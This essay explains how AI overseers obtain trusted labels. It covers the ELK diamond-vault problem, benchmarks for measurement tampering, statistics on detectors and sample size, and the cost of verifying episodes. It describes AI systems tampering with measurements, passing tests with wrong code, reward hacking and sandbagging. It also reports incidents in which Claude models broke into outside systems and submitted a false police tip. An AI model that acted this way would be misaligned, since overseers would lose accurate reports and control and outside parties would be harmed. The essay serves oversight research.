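# Sources of trusted labels for AI oversight and what each costs

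## What a trusted label is and why overseers need them

When an AI system works on a task, somebody has to find out whether the task got done. The overseer, the person or team responsible for the system, usually relies on measurements rather than looking directly. Measurements are observable signs of the outcome, such as a camera image or the result of a software test. A system that only makes the measurements look good therefore gets the same credit as one that does the work. A trusted label is a statement of an example's true outcome that the overseer has good reason to believe, whatever the ordinary measurements show. Such labels cost money, and what that money buys depends greatly on how the labels are obtained.

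### The diamond in the vault

The standard illustration comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that runs the security system of a building with a diamond inside. The AI's main component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos like those. Most of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, so people can judge a plan only by its predicted video.

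Suppose the search finds a plan that leaves the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there. The overseer sees only the video, which looks perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly unless its calculations included the tampering somewhere. This information is part of the predictor's latent knowledge, and the problem of getting it out of the model is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

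Developers could attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, using situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two quite different reporters would fit those training answers equally well. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when a video fools people. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses this distinction as the starting point for training language models under oversight of varying quality.

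To separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues point to examples in which a person watching the video could not tell what happened, but the overseer has some other way of knowing. On these examples, the human simulator gives the wrong answer and the direct translator gives the right one. This is the basic case for trusted labels. A label can distinguish the reporters only if the case would fool a person watching the video. Otherwise both reporters give the same answer, however certain the label is.

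### Worst cases and easier versions

Christiano and colleagues did not think such labels would be enough. In their approach, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails. One plausible failure is enough to reject the method, even if the situation is unlikely. For example, the builder might propose using labels from a human operator who fools the camera on purpose and then records what really happened. These labels help, because a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. But the breaker then imagines a reporter that makes the best possible use of human understanding, and so spots any trick a human operator could devise. This reporter passes the whole training set but still misses an attack that exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

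That standard matters because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to find a replacement.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a version of the pessimistic result. Suppose an evaluator gives correct feedback throughout training but would err in some situation outside it. Suppose also that the training method has no preference among agents that are equally capable on the training cases. Then the method may produce an "evaluation simulator", an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest one. They also prove that if the evaluator's training feedback contains mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

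The first result rules out certainty but doesn't give probabilities, so an overseer who only needs to catch most tampering can still get a lot from labels. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine more than behaviour, such as the model's internal workings. The second result is the more practical warning, because a model trained on labels with systematic errors learns those errors along with everything else.

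Narrower versions of the problem make assumptions that help the overseer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* assumes the overseer has a set of cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. For each new case, the overseer then asks whether the diamond appears on camera for the same reason. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* also assumes that the measurements are good enough to determine the outcome as long as nobody tampers with them, which rules out innocent error. Both versions need a set of examples free of tampering, which somebody has to produce and have grounds to trust.

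### Trusted and untrusted sets

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets built around this easier problem. In its terms, the trusted set is the examples that have trusted labels, and the untrusted set is the wider and harder body of examples for which the overseer knows only the measurements. A split like this could arise in ordinary development. A company first trains an AI to imitate human demonstrations, while people still understand what it does. The company then rewards the AI for good measurements, and after enough of this training, people may no longer understand what it does.

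Sometimes all the measurements report success. If the outcome did occur, the example is a real positive, and if it did not, a fake positive. Roger and colleagues illustrate a fake positive with a very small program:

```python
# Task: write a function 'add' that returns the sum of its two arguments
# Measurements: add(1, 1) == 2   and   add(2, 2) == 4

def add(x, y):
    return 2 * x
```

Both tests pass because doubling a number gives the same result as adding it to itself. But the function is wrong, since `add(1, 2)` returns 2. Changing the last line to `return x + y` produces a real positive, a correct function that passes the same two tests. The test results are therefore the same for both programs.

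Measurement tampering means making several measurements indicate success when the wanted outcome did not occur. In the vault version of these datasets, it can be blatant, with code that deletes the diamond and rewrites the function that displays the vault's contents. A fake positive can also occur without scheming. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests a task asked for but put them in a new file when the task required an existing one. The benchmark still gave it credit, which the paper calls an "unearned pass" and attributes to a weak checker.

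Whoever does the labelling has to decide what the label is about. As used here, a trusted label is about the outcome. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of a small language model solving programming-contest problems, separately labels whether the model attempted a shortcut and whether a shortcut fooled the visible grader. In 150 runs the model took a shortcut but its program also passed the hidden tests, so those runs count as attempts and not as successful exploits. Making these distinctions took 136,900 individual judgements, and a simple rule supplied the labels for another 36,661 runs.

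Roger and colleagues assume that nobody can get the truth for any case in the untrusted set, since those are the cases people don't understand. This assumption keeps a benchmark simple, but it doesn't always hold in practice. An investigator who is paid to spend long enough on one strange episode may well find out what happened, and that episode then joins the trusted set.

### Correct labels and believable ones

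Whether a label can be trusted depends on how someone arrived at it, and in particular on whether the grounds for it would still hold if the measurements were false. Being correct most of the time is not enough to make labels useful. If tampering is rare, an overseer who copied the test results into the label column would be right nearly all the time, but the labels would be wrong on exactly the fake positives, and the overseer would have no way of finding them.

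*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives an example of such grounds. The paper confirms a hack only when a program contains a known trick, passes the ordinary, exploitable tests and fails a stricter set. None of these signs is enough alone. A program can pass the ordinary tests by solving the task, the suspicious code might never run or might be unnecessary because the solution is correct anyway, and a program can fail the strict tests for unrelated reasons. The rule will miss tricks that nobody has catalogued, but it gives reasons for each positive label.

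The same worry is worse when the label concerns a model's intentions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks the confidently labelled examples needed to test such a detector. A model that states a falsehood may be deceiving someone or playing a role, or its prompt may have changed what it believes. Labels about outcomes avoid most of this problem, because whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on what the model intends or believes. But they also check less. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches the agent's own best guess, and a trusted label can directly test only whether an answer is truthful.

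### What the labels are for

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent completes 100,000 episodes, each a complete run on one task. It fools every visible check in 1 out of 100 episodes, which makes 1,000 fake positives. The overseer has $50,000 to spend on labels.

Overseers can use some of the labels to train a detector, a classifier that tells real positives from fake ones. The training examples should be varied, and if the method learns from tampered examples, they should include many of those. A random sample of 1,000 episodes from the invented agent would contain about 10 tampered ones. It makes sense to include a much higher proportion of tampered episodes in the training sample than really occurs, since nobody is using that sample to estimate how common tampering is.

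A trained detector only produces scores, so someone has to decide which scores count as suspicious. AUROC, the usual summary of a detector's quality, doesn't help with that decision because it doesn't involve a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random real positive above a random fake positive, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) gives an example from another field, the detection of statistical marks hidden in AI-written text. One detector averaged 0.986 on the equivalent measure but caught none of the marked text in any of eleven languages when they shared a single threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each language brought the average catch to about 80%. The sample used to set a threshold therefore has to resemble the episodes the detector will face in use. It should also exclude the training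 examples, because a detector's scores are likely to look better on them than elsewhere.

An overseer may be able to choose a threshold without any labels. Roger and colleagues tried this on their vault data by treating the scores of all the positive examples as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fake positives and one for real ones. They aimed to let through 5% of fake positives and came fairly close, with 3.8% for one detector and 3.5% for another, but they warn that real data may form messier clusters. They could also check the result against true labels they had held back, whereas an overseer in the field would first have to obtain some.

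The remaining use of trusted labels is to estimate how often the detector fails. This needs fresh examples, because a threshold chosen on one sample fits the chance features of that sample. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector of hidden triggers in language models in this way. It sets the threshold on 50 clean prompts, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. On 50 other clean prompts, the rate was modestly higher, ranging from 5.2% to 7.6% across eight settings.

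For this use, the proportion of fake to real positives matters as well. A detector might flag 90% of fake positives and 5% of real ones. On a test set split evenly between the two, about 95% of its flags would be right. On the invented agent's work, if we assume for simplicity that the other 99,000 episodes are all real positives, it would raise 900 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so only about 15% would be right. Roger and colleagues made fake positives 40% of the validation data in two of their datasets. That is sensible for comparing detectors, but it would badly mislead anyone forecasting how many flags will be false. For that forecast, an overseer needs a random sample of real episodes, or a sample whose skew is known and can be corrected for.

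### Five places to get them

The ELK report contains early forms of all five sources. Verification in depth means investigating a single episode until its outcome is clear, for example by going to the vault and looking. Hidden sensors are measurements kept from the AI and out of its training, and redundant sensors are several measurements of the same outcome, whose disagreement shows that something is wrong. Expert labels are judgements by people skilled enough to notice what an ordinary reviewer would miss. Constructed cases have a known answer because their maker designed them, as when an operator deliberately fools the camera. Easy questions are those people can already answer confidently, as when the AI running the vault is too weak to do anything subtle.

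For the invented coding agent, assume these prices:

| Source | Assumed price | What $50,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Verified episodes | $500 each | 100 labels |
| Hidden sensor | $20,000 once | a reading on all 100,000 episodes, with $30,000 left |
| Expert labels | $50 each | 1,000 labels |
| Constructed cases | $2 each | 25,000 labels |
| Easy questions | $1 each | 50,000 labels |

The table shows how many labels each source can supply, but not their coverage, meaning which kinds of cases in the untrusted set also appear in the trusted set. Both matter for every source. For example, a hundred verified episodes drawn at random would include one fake positive on average, while fifty thousand easy questions might include none.

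## How the number and range of trusted labels limit what they show

A hundred verified episodes from the invented coding agent contain only one tampered case on average, so the overseer's sample may well contain none. Let p be the base rate, the share of all episodes in which tampering occurs, and let n be the number of episodes the overseer picks at random and labels. The sample contains np tampered cases on average, and the probability that it contains none is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 100, the overseer has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of spending the whole $50,000 and seeing no tampering. The chance of exactly one tampered case is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more.

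### What a clean sample rules out

Finding nothing is still informative, because a high base rate would have made it unlikely. The 95% upper bound on the base rate is the value of p at which a sample of n episodes would have a 1-in-20 chance of being clean. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 100 clean episodes the bound is about 3%, so as far as the overseer can tell, the invented agent might have tampered in nearly 3,000 of its 100,000 episodes. After 1,000 clean episodes the bound would be 0.3%.

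Rearranged, the same formula shows that a 95% chance of seeing at least one tampered case requires 3/p labels, or about 300 for the invented agent. These would cost $150,000 as verified episodes, three times the budget, or $15,000 as expert labels. Even then, the rate would be hard to estimate from one case. One tampered episode in 100 is consistent with a base rate from about 0.05% to 4.7% (a 90% confidence interval), or about 50 to 4,700 tampered episodes for this agent.

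Testing a detector takes even more labels, because only tampered episodes show how much tampering it misses. If the overseer buys 1,000 expert labels on random episodes, about 10 will be for tampered ones, and the other 990 will only help measure false alarms. If the detector catches all 10, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 26%, so it could still be missing about 260 of the agent's 1,000 fake positives.

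Checking only the episodes that the detector passed doesn't avoid the need for many labels. A detector that catches 90% of the tampering and wrongly flags 5% of honest work would pass about 94,000 episodes, including 100 tampered ones. A random sample of 100 passed episodes would contain no tampering 90% of the time, but this would still happen 35% of the time if the detector caught no tampering at all.

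All of this assumes the labels are right. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of AI agents' runs, includes 8,229 runs that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks are benign but has not checked thoroughly. METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong, and it reports monitor performance only on the runs it has fully reviewed. That error rate would be too high to measure a base rate of 1%. If it applied to 1,000 labels on the invented agent's work, about 59 honest episodes would be labeled "tampered", along with about 9 in which the agent did tamper.

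Errors in trusted labels may do less harm when training a detector than when estimating a rate. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a supposedly clean trusted set that contains some examples with the hidden trigger the detector is meant to catch. Detection got worse only gradually as the share of these examples rose to 5%.

Small samples also vary in which examples they contain. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. These detectors compare a model's internal activity with a labelled reference set. For one model and one family of attacks, redrawing the reference set moved the detection rate anywhere between 0% and 100% on the same attack prompts, while the overall AUROC hardly changed. The choice of examples can therefore matter as much as their number.

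### Why more labels of the same kind may not help

Suppose the overseer is choosing between two detectors. Detector A has learned to recognise whether the outcome occurred, and Detector B whether all the measurements indicate success. Like the direct translator and the human simulator, they give different answers only when appearances are misleading, so both are always right on a trusted set without tampering.

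More labels help only if some of them fall on cases where detectors A and B disagree. If A and B disagree on a share d of the cases from which the overseer draws labels, then n labels include at least one disagreement with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n. A 95% chance of one takes about 3/d labels, or 3,000 if d is 1 in 1,000. If d is zero, no number of labels will include a disagreement. The hypothetical overseer could spend the whole budget on 50,000 easy questions, where A and B always agree, and reduce ordinary sampling error without learning anything more about which detector to use.

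Machine learning researchers call this a complete spurious correlation. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gives one example using bird photographs. All the labelled photographs show either land birds on land or waterbirds on water, so the labels could refer to either the bird or the background. Adding more photographs of these two kinds would not show which was meant. A labelled photograph of a waterbird on land would, as would a label on an episode where A and B disagree.

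In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee and colleagues first train several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but give different predictions on new inputs. They then use extra information, such as a few labels for those new inputs, to choose between the classifiers. In the invented example, one $500 investigation of an episode that A classifies as a failure and B as a success would be enough to choose between them, provided the investigator gets it right. The method works only if the right classifier is among the candidates, and Daniels and colleagues warn that the classifiers may instead learn to disagree about some unrelated feature.

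One objection to this whole argument is that training doesn't pick at random among the classifiers that fit the data. It tends to favour some over others, and may favour the right one. Roger and colleagues expect training on trusted labels alone to work when the untrusted cases are not too different from the trusted ones and the true outcome is easier for the model to compute than the combined result of the measurements. This is reasonable, and training may often find the right classifier. But that would be because of the way models learn, and the trusted labels themselves can't confirm that the classifier is the right one.

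### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

Statisticians have a standard correction for a sample that doesn't resemble the population. Let T(x) be the share, or density, of cases of kind x in the trusted set, and U(x) the same for the untrusted set. Each trusted example gets a weight of U(x)/T(x), so that underrepresented kinds count for more. If L(x) is a detector's error rate on cases of kind x, the weighted average works out as follows:

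```
sum of  T(x) × [U(x) / T(x)] × L(x)   =   sum of  U(x) × L(x)
```

The right-hand side is the detector's error rate on the untrusted set, which is what the overseer wants to know. Suppose 80% of the trusted episodes are short tasks and 20% are long ones, while the invented agent's real work is split evenly between the two. The detector is wrong on 2% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, so its unweighted error rate on the trusted set is 3.6%. Weighting short tasks by 0.625 and long ones by 2.5 raises the estimate to 6%, the correct rate for the agent's real work.

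But the cancellation on the left works only where T(x) is greater than zero. If the trusted set contains no cases of some kind, the weight for that kind requires dividing by zero, and in practice there is no example to weight, so those cases drop out of the sum. If none of the trusted episodes involved tampering, the invented agent's 1,000 tampered episodes would drop out, and the estimate would stay at 6% whether the detector caught all of them or none. The estimated overall error rate would be off by at most about one percentage point, because tampered episodes are only 1% of the agent's work. The overseer, however, needs to know the share of tampering caught, which could be anything from 0% to 100%.

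Very little overlap is nearly as bad. If 1 in 10,000 trusted examples is tampered and the real rate is 1 in 100, each tampered example gets a weight of about 100. A set of 25,000 labels would contain two or three tampered examples, and the whole estimate for tampering would depend on them.

An overseer can easily believe that the trusted set overlaps with the agent's real work when it doesn't. The overseer has to choose which features define a "kind" of case, and will naturally choose visible ones such as task length or programming language. The trusted set can match the real work on all of these features and still contain no tampering. The overseer can't add tampering to the list of features without knowing which untrusted episodes are tampered.

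A common remedy for spurious correlations is to give extra weight in training to the labelled examples that break the pattern. Roger and colleagues point out that this can't work directly on their problem, because there are no known tampered examples to upweight.

### Four datasets with known answers

Only an experiment can show which rule a model learns from a trusted set that contains no tampering. Roger and colleagues ran the first such experiment for measurement tampering in 2023. They had true labels for all four datasets but withheld the labels for untrusted cases from the detectors they tested. They drew the trusted set differently each time.

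In the diamond dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include a diamond. The researchers wrote 29 easy templates for the actions and 76 hard ones. They chose the easy ones so that they never made all three measurements positive when the diamond was gone. Trusted programs use only easy templates, while untrusted programs mix easy and hard ones.

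In the second dataset, GPT-4 writes stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. Each story ends once the AI has described its plan. GPT-4 then predicts what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and going through the transactions. It also answers whether the money is really in the account, and this answer is treated as the truth. The trusted stories come from a narrower set of prompts than the untrusted ones and use very simple English. In some untrusted stories, the AI makes a real profit by hacking or forgery, so stories in which the money is really there can sound like tampering.

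The text properties dataset is more complicated. Each input is a passage from the web with a list of conditions, and each condition that holds triggers changes to the passage. When the last condition holds, it always adds expressions of joy, some predictions and a reference to a film. The detector has to determine whether the last condition holds, and three measurements check whether the rewritten passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. Other conditions can trigger similar changes, so all three measurements may be positive even when the last condition doesn't hold. Trusted inputs use a separate group of conditions and never include similar changes from other conditions.

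The task in the last dataset is to determine whether a function is correct, with test results as the measurements. Trusted functions have at most four lines. A short function can still pass the tests and be wrong, so Roger and colleagues also removed every short function that was wrong but passed at least one test. This rule would have removed the doubling program shown earlier.

| Dataset | What makes an example trusted | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives |
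|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Easy code templates only | 25,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Generated stories | Fewer prompt variations, simple English | 3,825 | about 420 | about 500 |
| Text properties | Separate conditions, no lookalike changes | 5,313 | about 1,330 | about 110 |
| Function correctness | At most four lines, misleading cases removed | 113,560 | about 11,400 | about 5,100 |

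The "true" labels are not equally reliable. In the diamond dataset, they come from running the code. For most of the function problems, Roger and colleagues treated programs written by GPT-4 as correct solutions and estimated that under 5% were wrong. Even an error rate that low could matter, because fake positives make up only 5% of the untrusted functions.

### Trusted labels alone against the ceiling

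Roger and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on the trusted labels alone. The first was a whole language model fine-tuned on the trusted examples. The second was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They first trained that model to predict the measurements on all the data, then froze it and fit the probe on the trusted examples. To find the upper limit on performance, they also trained detectors with the true labels for untrusted cases. They scored all the detectors by AUROC.

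On the stories, probes fitted to the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fake positives above real ones more often than not. A probe fitted with true labels was almost perfect. The model's internal activity therefore contained the information needed to tell real from fake, but the probes fitted to trusted labels learned something else. Roger and colleagues conclude that some feature separating the two runs opposite to what a probe naturally learns from the trusted stories, but they don't identify it. One guess is the quality of the plan, since some prompts for trusted stories asked for silly strategies or serious flaws, and a careful deception can look like a very good plan. An overseer could fix such a probe by reversing its scores, but would need labels for some fake positives to know that this was necessary.

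Having only about 420 trusted stories may have been part of the problem there. Scarcity is a much less likely explanation for the diamonds, where the detectors had 5,000 trusted examples, half of them positive. A program generated those examples, so the researchers could have made many more with almost no effort, but all of them would have come from the same 29 easy templates.

Four other techniques, which used the untrusted data without its true labels, did better on the diamonds than training on trusted labels alone. The paper is consistent about that, but not about how much better they did. According to its results section, none of the four came close to the probe trained on true labels, but according to its summary table and discussion, they nearly matched it. An appendix gives AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.91 for the best two. At 0.93, the detector puts 7 in 100 pairs of real and fake positives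 in the wrong order. That would cause a lot of trouble when 99 episodes in 100 are honest, although some people would call it close to perfect.

Another diamond result suggests that a wider range of labels can help even without any known tampering. When a measurement in this dataset indicates failure, the outcome almost certainly did not occur. An overseer can therefore safely treat many untrusted examples as failures, including examples from the hard templates. A detector trained on the trusted set and these untrusted failures reached 0.90, without using any untrusted example in which all measurements indicated success.

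The best techniques beat the trusted-only detectors on text properties but fell well short of the ceiling. No technique beat the simplest methods on function correctness, which had the most trusted examples of any dataset. The summary table shows a large gap there between the simple methods and the ceiling. This result is weaker evidence about labels than the others because the models were bad at the task, struggling even to predict which tests a function would pass.

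For the diamonds, fake positives made up 40% of the data used for training on true labels, compared with 10% of the ordinary untrusted set. The ceiling therefore shows what a detector can learn from plenty of labelled tampering, not what an overseer would get from true labels on a random sample. For the invented agent, such a sample would contain one tampered episode in every 100.

A detector may not need training examples of every individual tampering method it is meant to catch. Roger and colleagues made eight versions of the diamond dataset, each leaving out a random quarter of the hard templates. Detectors performed similarly on programs built from the missing templates and on those built from familiar ones. But the same people wrote both sets of templates, and with smaller models trained on less code, results depended heavily on which templates were missing.

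### Why the trusted sets contain no tampering

Roger and colleagues had two reasons for leaving labelled examples of tampering out of the trusted set, even though including them helps a lot. First, knowing the truth about a tampered example requires another measurement, such as a person's judgement after looking at the data, and they wanted methods that would still work when the AI could fool that measurement too. Second, they thought people might find it too hard to build convincing fake positives while still understanding the situation well enough to know the truth.

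The first reason is about the worst case, and it is strongest for AI systems that can fool any check their overseers devise. For weaker systems, relying on it means giving up information that an overseer could get. The second is a practical claim that may hold for some tasks but not others. It doesn't hold for short Python programs, since Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering in the diamond dataset themselves. They accept that both reasons are weaker when the AI has tampered with only some of the measurements, and say they left those cases out mostly for simplicity.

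The datasets are also limited evidence about AI systems in use. The researchers generated all the discrepancies, so no AI had an incentive to tamper or avoid detection. The models under test were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that asking a capable language model for the truth would solve some of the datasets, and they labelled the stories this way. They avoided it as a solution because they expect it to fail on cases that people don't understand, where a model would probably report what people believe.

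In *RH-Detect* (2026), the best three of the more recent language models reach an AUROC of 0.96 when they judge for themselves whether an AI has cheated on its task. The stronger models are nearly perfect on reward tampering and do worst on a small category of cases in which an AI exploits its environment. A high overall score can therefore hide poor performance on one category, and when that category is small, there are few labels to measure the weakness with. *RH-Detect* also warns that pooling cases from several sources can inflate the AUROC, because a detector gets credit for telling easy positives from one source apart from easy negatives from another.

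### Unlabelled episodes and an assumption about the base rate

Daniels and colleagues returned to the diamonds and the stories in 2025 with a method called ACE, which trains two classifiers that must both be right on the trusted examples. It then finds the unlabelled untrusted examples where the two disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. Daniels and colleagues reason that the AI never tampers when the wanted outcome occurred, so they treat the disputed cases as failures that look like successes. The overseer can therefore keep the classifier that calls those cases failures, and needs no extra labels to choose it.

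ACE clearly beat training on trusted labels alone on both datasets. The best earlier technique, which learns from inconsistent measurements, scored higher than ACE on both, with 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, though ACE came within one percentage point of it on the diamonds. Daniels and colleagues cite 0.95 and 0.86 as the scores in the original paper. They suspect that the gap between the two sets of scores comes from random differences in training, and they warn against comparing them directly.

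These results don't contradict the argument about A and B, because ACE uses more than the trusted labels, including unlabelled episodes from the wider set. An overseer may not have such episodes before the AI starts work. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests the two situations separately, with some detectors that use only trusted data and others that can also use unlabelled test data.

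ACE also needs an assumed minimum for how often the two classifiers disagree. Daniels and colleagues set it at 10%, which is about the share of fake positives in the untrusted data. They prove that, for two classifiers, the training objective is guaranteed to give its best score to the correct pair only if the assumed minimum is no higher than the true rate. On the invented agent's work, where the true rate is 1%, a minimum of 10% would push the classifiers to disagree about 10,000 episodes, at least 9,000 of them honest. Daniels and colleagues suggest finding a safe minimum by raising it until the method's error on held-out data gets noticeably worse. This gave a very strong signal on artificial image datasets and a moderate one on more realistic ones, but they chose the cut-off using the true answers. The other way to set the minimum is to label a random sample of episodes. If the overseer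 labeled a hundred and all were clean, that would give only an upper limit of 3% on the true rate.

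## Verifying single episodes in depth

To verify an episode in depth, an investigator examines the real-world outcome, or the full record of what the AI did, to work out what happened. For a coding agent, that might mean rebuilding the program on a clean machine, writing new tests that the agent never saw and reading every command in the log. For a laboratory result, it would mean repeating the experiment. Having an expert judge only from a supplied record takes less work but is a weaker check. The investigator can keep asking for more evidence until the answer no longer depends on anything the AI could have faked.

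### What an investigation costs

The obvious cost is a skilled engineer's time. At $100 an hour, the $500 assumed for the invented agent buys five hours, which is enough to examine a small program closely but not a large one. The investigator also needs access to logs, machines and people, computing power to rerun the work, and days or weeks of calendar time.

In September 2026, Anthropic described its investigation of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents covered seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. To look for others, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search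 found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Only three of the four had been investigated in depth by then. The investigators read the models' actions and written reasoning, asked the models follow-up questions, examined their internal activity, and restarted them from chosen points with altered evidence to see whether they would act differently. METR also agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who were free to share confidential information. Investigating every episode this thoroughly would be too expensive for anyone.

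The extra work changed the conclusion. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. But in the restarts, making it clearer to one model, Claude Mythos 5, that the systems were real did little to change its behaviour, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that what the models wrote didn't justify such strong claims about what they believed.

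### A budget for each action

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), by AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, describes an AI that takes too many actions for people to study each one in depth, though they would eventually understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it. The overseer therefore has to decide how much effort to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a bad action must be to go undetected. Shlegeris argues that this problem matters more than the one people often picture, an AI whose actions no human could ever understand.

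For the invented agent, $50,000 spread over 100,000 episodes is 50 cents each. Verifying every episode at $500 would cost $50 million.

It helps to give each act of tampering a price of discovery, meaning the amount an investigator would have to spend to uncover it. Let B be the total budget, b the amount spent on each check, p the base rate, and F(b) the share of tampering whose price of discovery is b or less. If the overseer picks episodes at random, the expected number of tampered episodes found is:

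```
found  =  (B / b)  ×  p  ×  F(b)
```

Suppose that a $500 check uncovers 60% of the invented agent's tampering and a $2,000 check uncovers 90%. The overseer can afford 100 of the cheaper checks, which find 0.6 tampered episodes on average, or 25 of the more expensive ones, which find about 0.2. An overseer who counts discoveries will therefore prefer the cheaper checks. But those checks miss the other 40% of the tampering, however many the overseer buys, and an investigator who examines one of the missed episodes will give it a trusted label of "honest".

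If an investigator finds the trick, the question is therefore mostly settled. A clean verdict is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a $500 investigation found nothing.

Some readers of the post asked what it would mean to "understand" an action. One reply gives the example of an agent that submits a change to a code base and a reviewer who has to rate the change and decide whether it adds a vulnerability. The reviewer only has to judge how good this change is, which is much easier than knowing the best possible change. This is why the argument is fairly convincing for code.

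Shlegeris accepts that the argument has a limit. Some actions could be so subtle that checking one would cost more than the whole AI project, and it would then make no difference whether people couldn't understand the action or merely couldn't afford to. Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come earlier, from systems that are not far beyond human ability. An overseer who doubts this should put less weight on the argument. The cost of discovery also depends on which records survive. Even a crude trick may be impossible to prove once somebody has deleted the logs and reused the machine.

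The argument also applies to training. If larger models learn more from each example, developers may do best to use far fewer labels than they do today and spend far more on each. Shlegeris calls for research on that trade-off and on how the quality of human oversight changes with spending.

### Labels that come too late

Shlegeris distinguishes two limits on an overseer's supply of labels, throughput and latency. Throughput is the number of labels of a given quality that the budget allows, and latency is how long each one takes to arrive. Hiring more investigators raises throughput and shortens the queue, but an investigation that needs two weeks of sequential work still takes two weeks. An agent that needs approval before a dangerous action sits idle until the investigation is done. Late labels also make training less effective when a model learns continuously from its own recent work.

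A case from 2026 shows how long the wait can be. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work, including submitting sensitive forms when they should not have. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model was given a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented sighting through the tip form.

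Anthropic found the tip in its own logs 72 days later, on September 28. The company had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving "lower-risk" tasks like this one until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It stopped the test the day it found the tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the police say they heard on October 7, nine days after the discovery, while Anthropic says October 8. Anthropic says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay unacceptable.

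The transcript waited more than two months for review, which then took at most ten days. Reviewing cybersecurity tests first was reasonable, since they had produced worse incidents, but it meant that the mistakes nobody expected were found last.

Anthropic's logs were not enough to establish what became of the tip. The police had to search their own records, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it marked as spam and never forwarded. Verifying the outcome required both organisations' records, and only one organisation knew there was anything to look for.

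When labels come late, agents can also repeat a mistake before anyone flags it. Novaknown describes press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. Labeling the May application soon after it was submitted might have prevented the other 19.

A label may also arrive after the developer has moved on from the system it describes. One of the four cybersecurity incidents took place in January 2026 and came to light in August. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic cites the model's age as one reason it has not yet studied the incident as deeply as the others. A deep study takes time even when the relevant runs are already known. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test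 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out 80 days later.

### What METR's reviewers looked at

MALT, a collection of agent runs that METR released in October 2025, is an example of careful review on a larger scale. It has 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. METR employees and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the runs (about a quarter) by hand. They judged 1,014 benign and found behaviour of interest in the other 1,676, mainly reward hacking (attempts to get round the rules of a task) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

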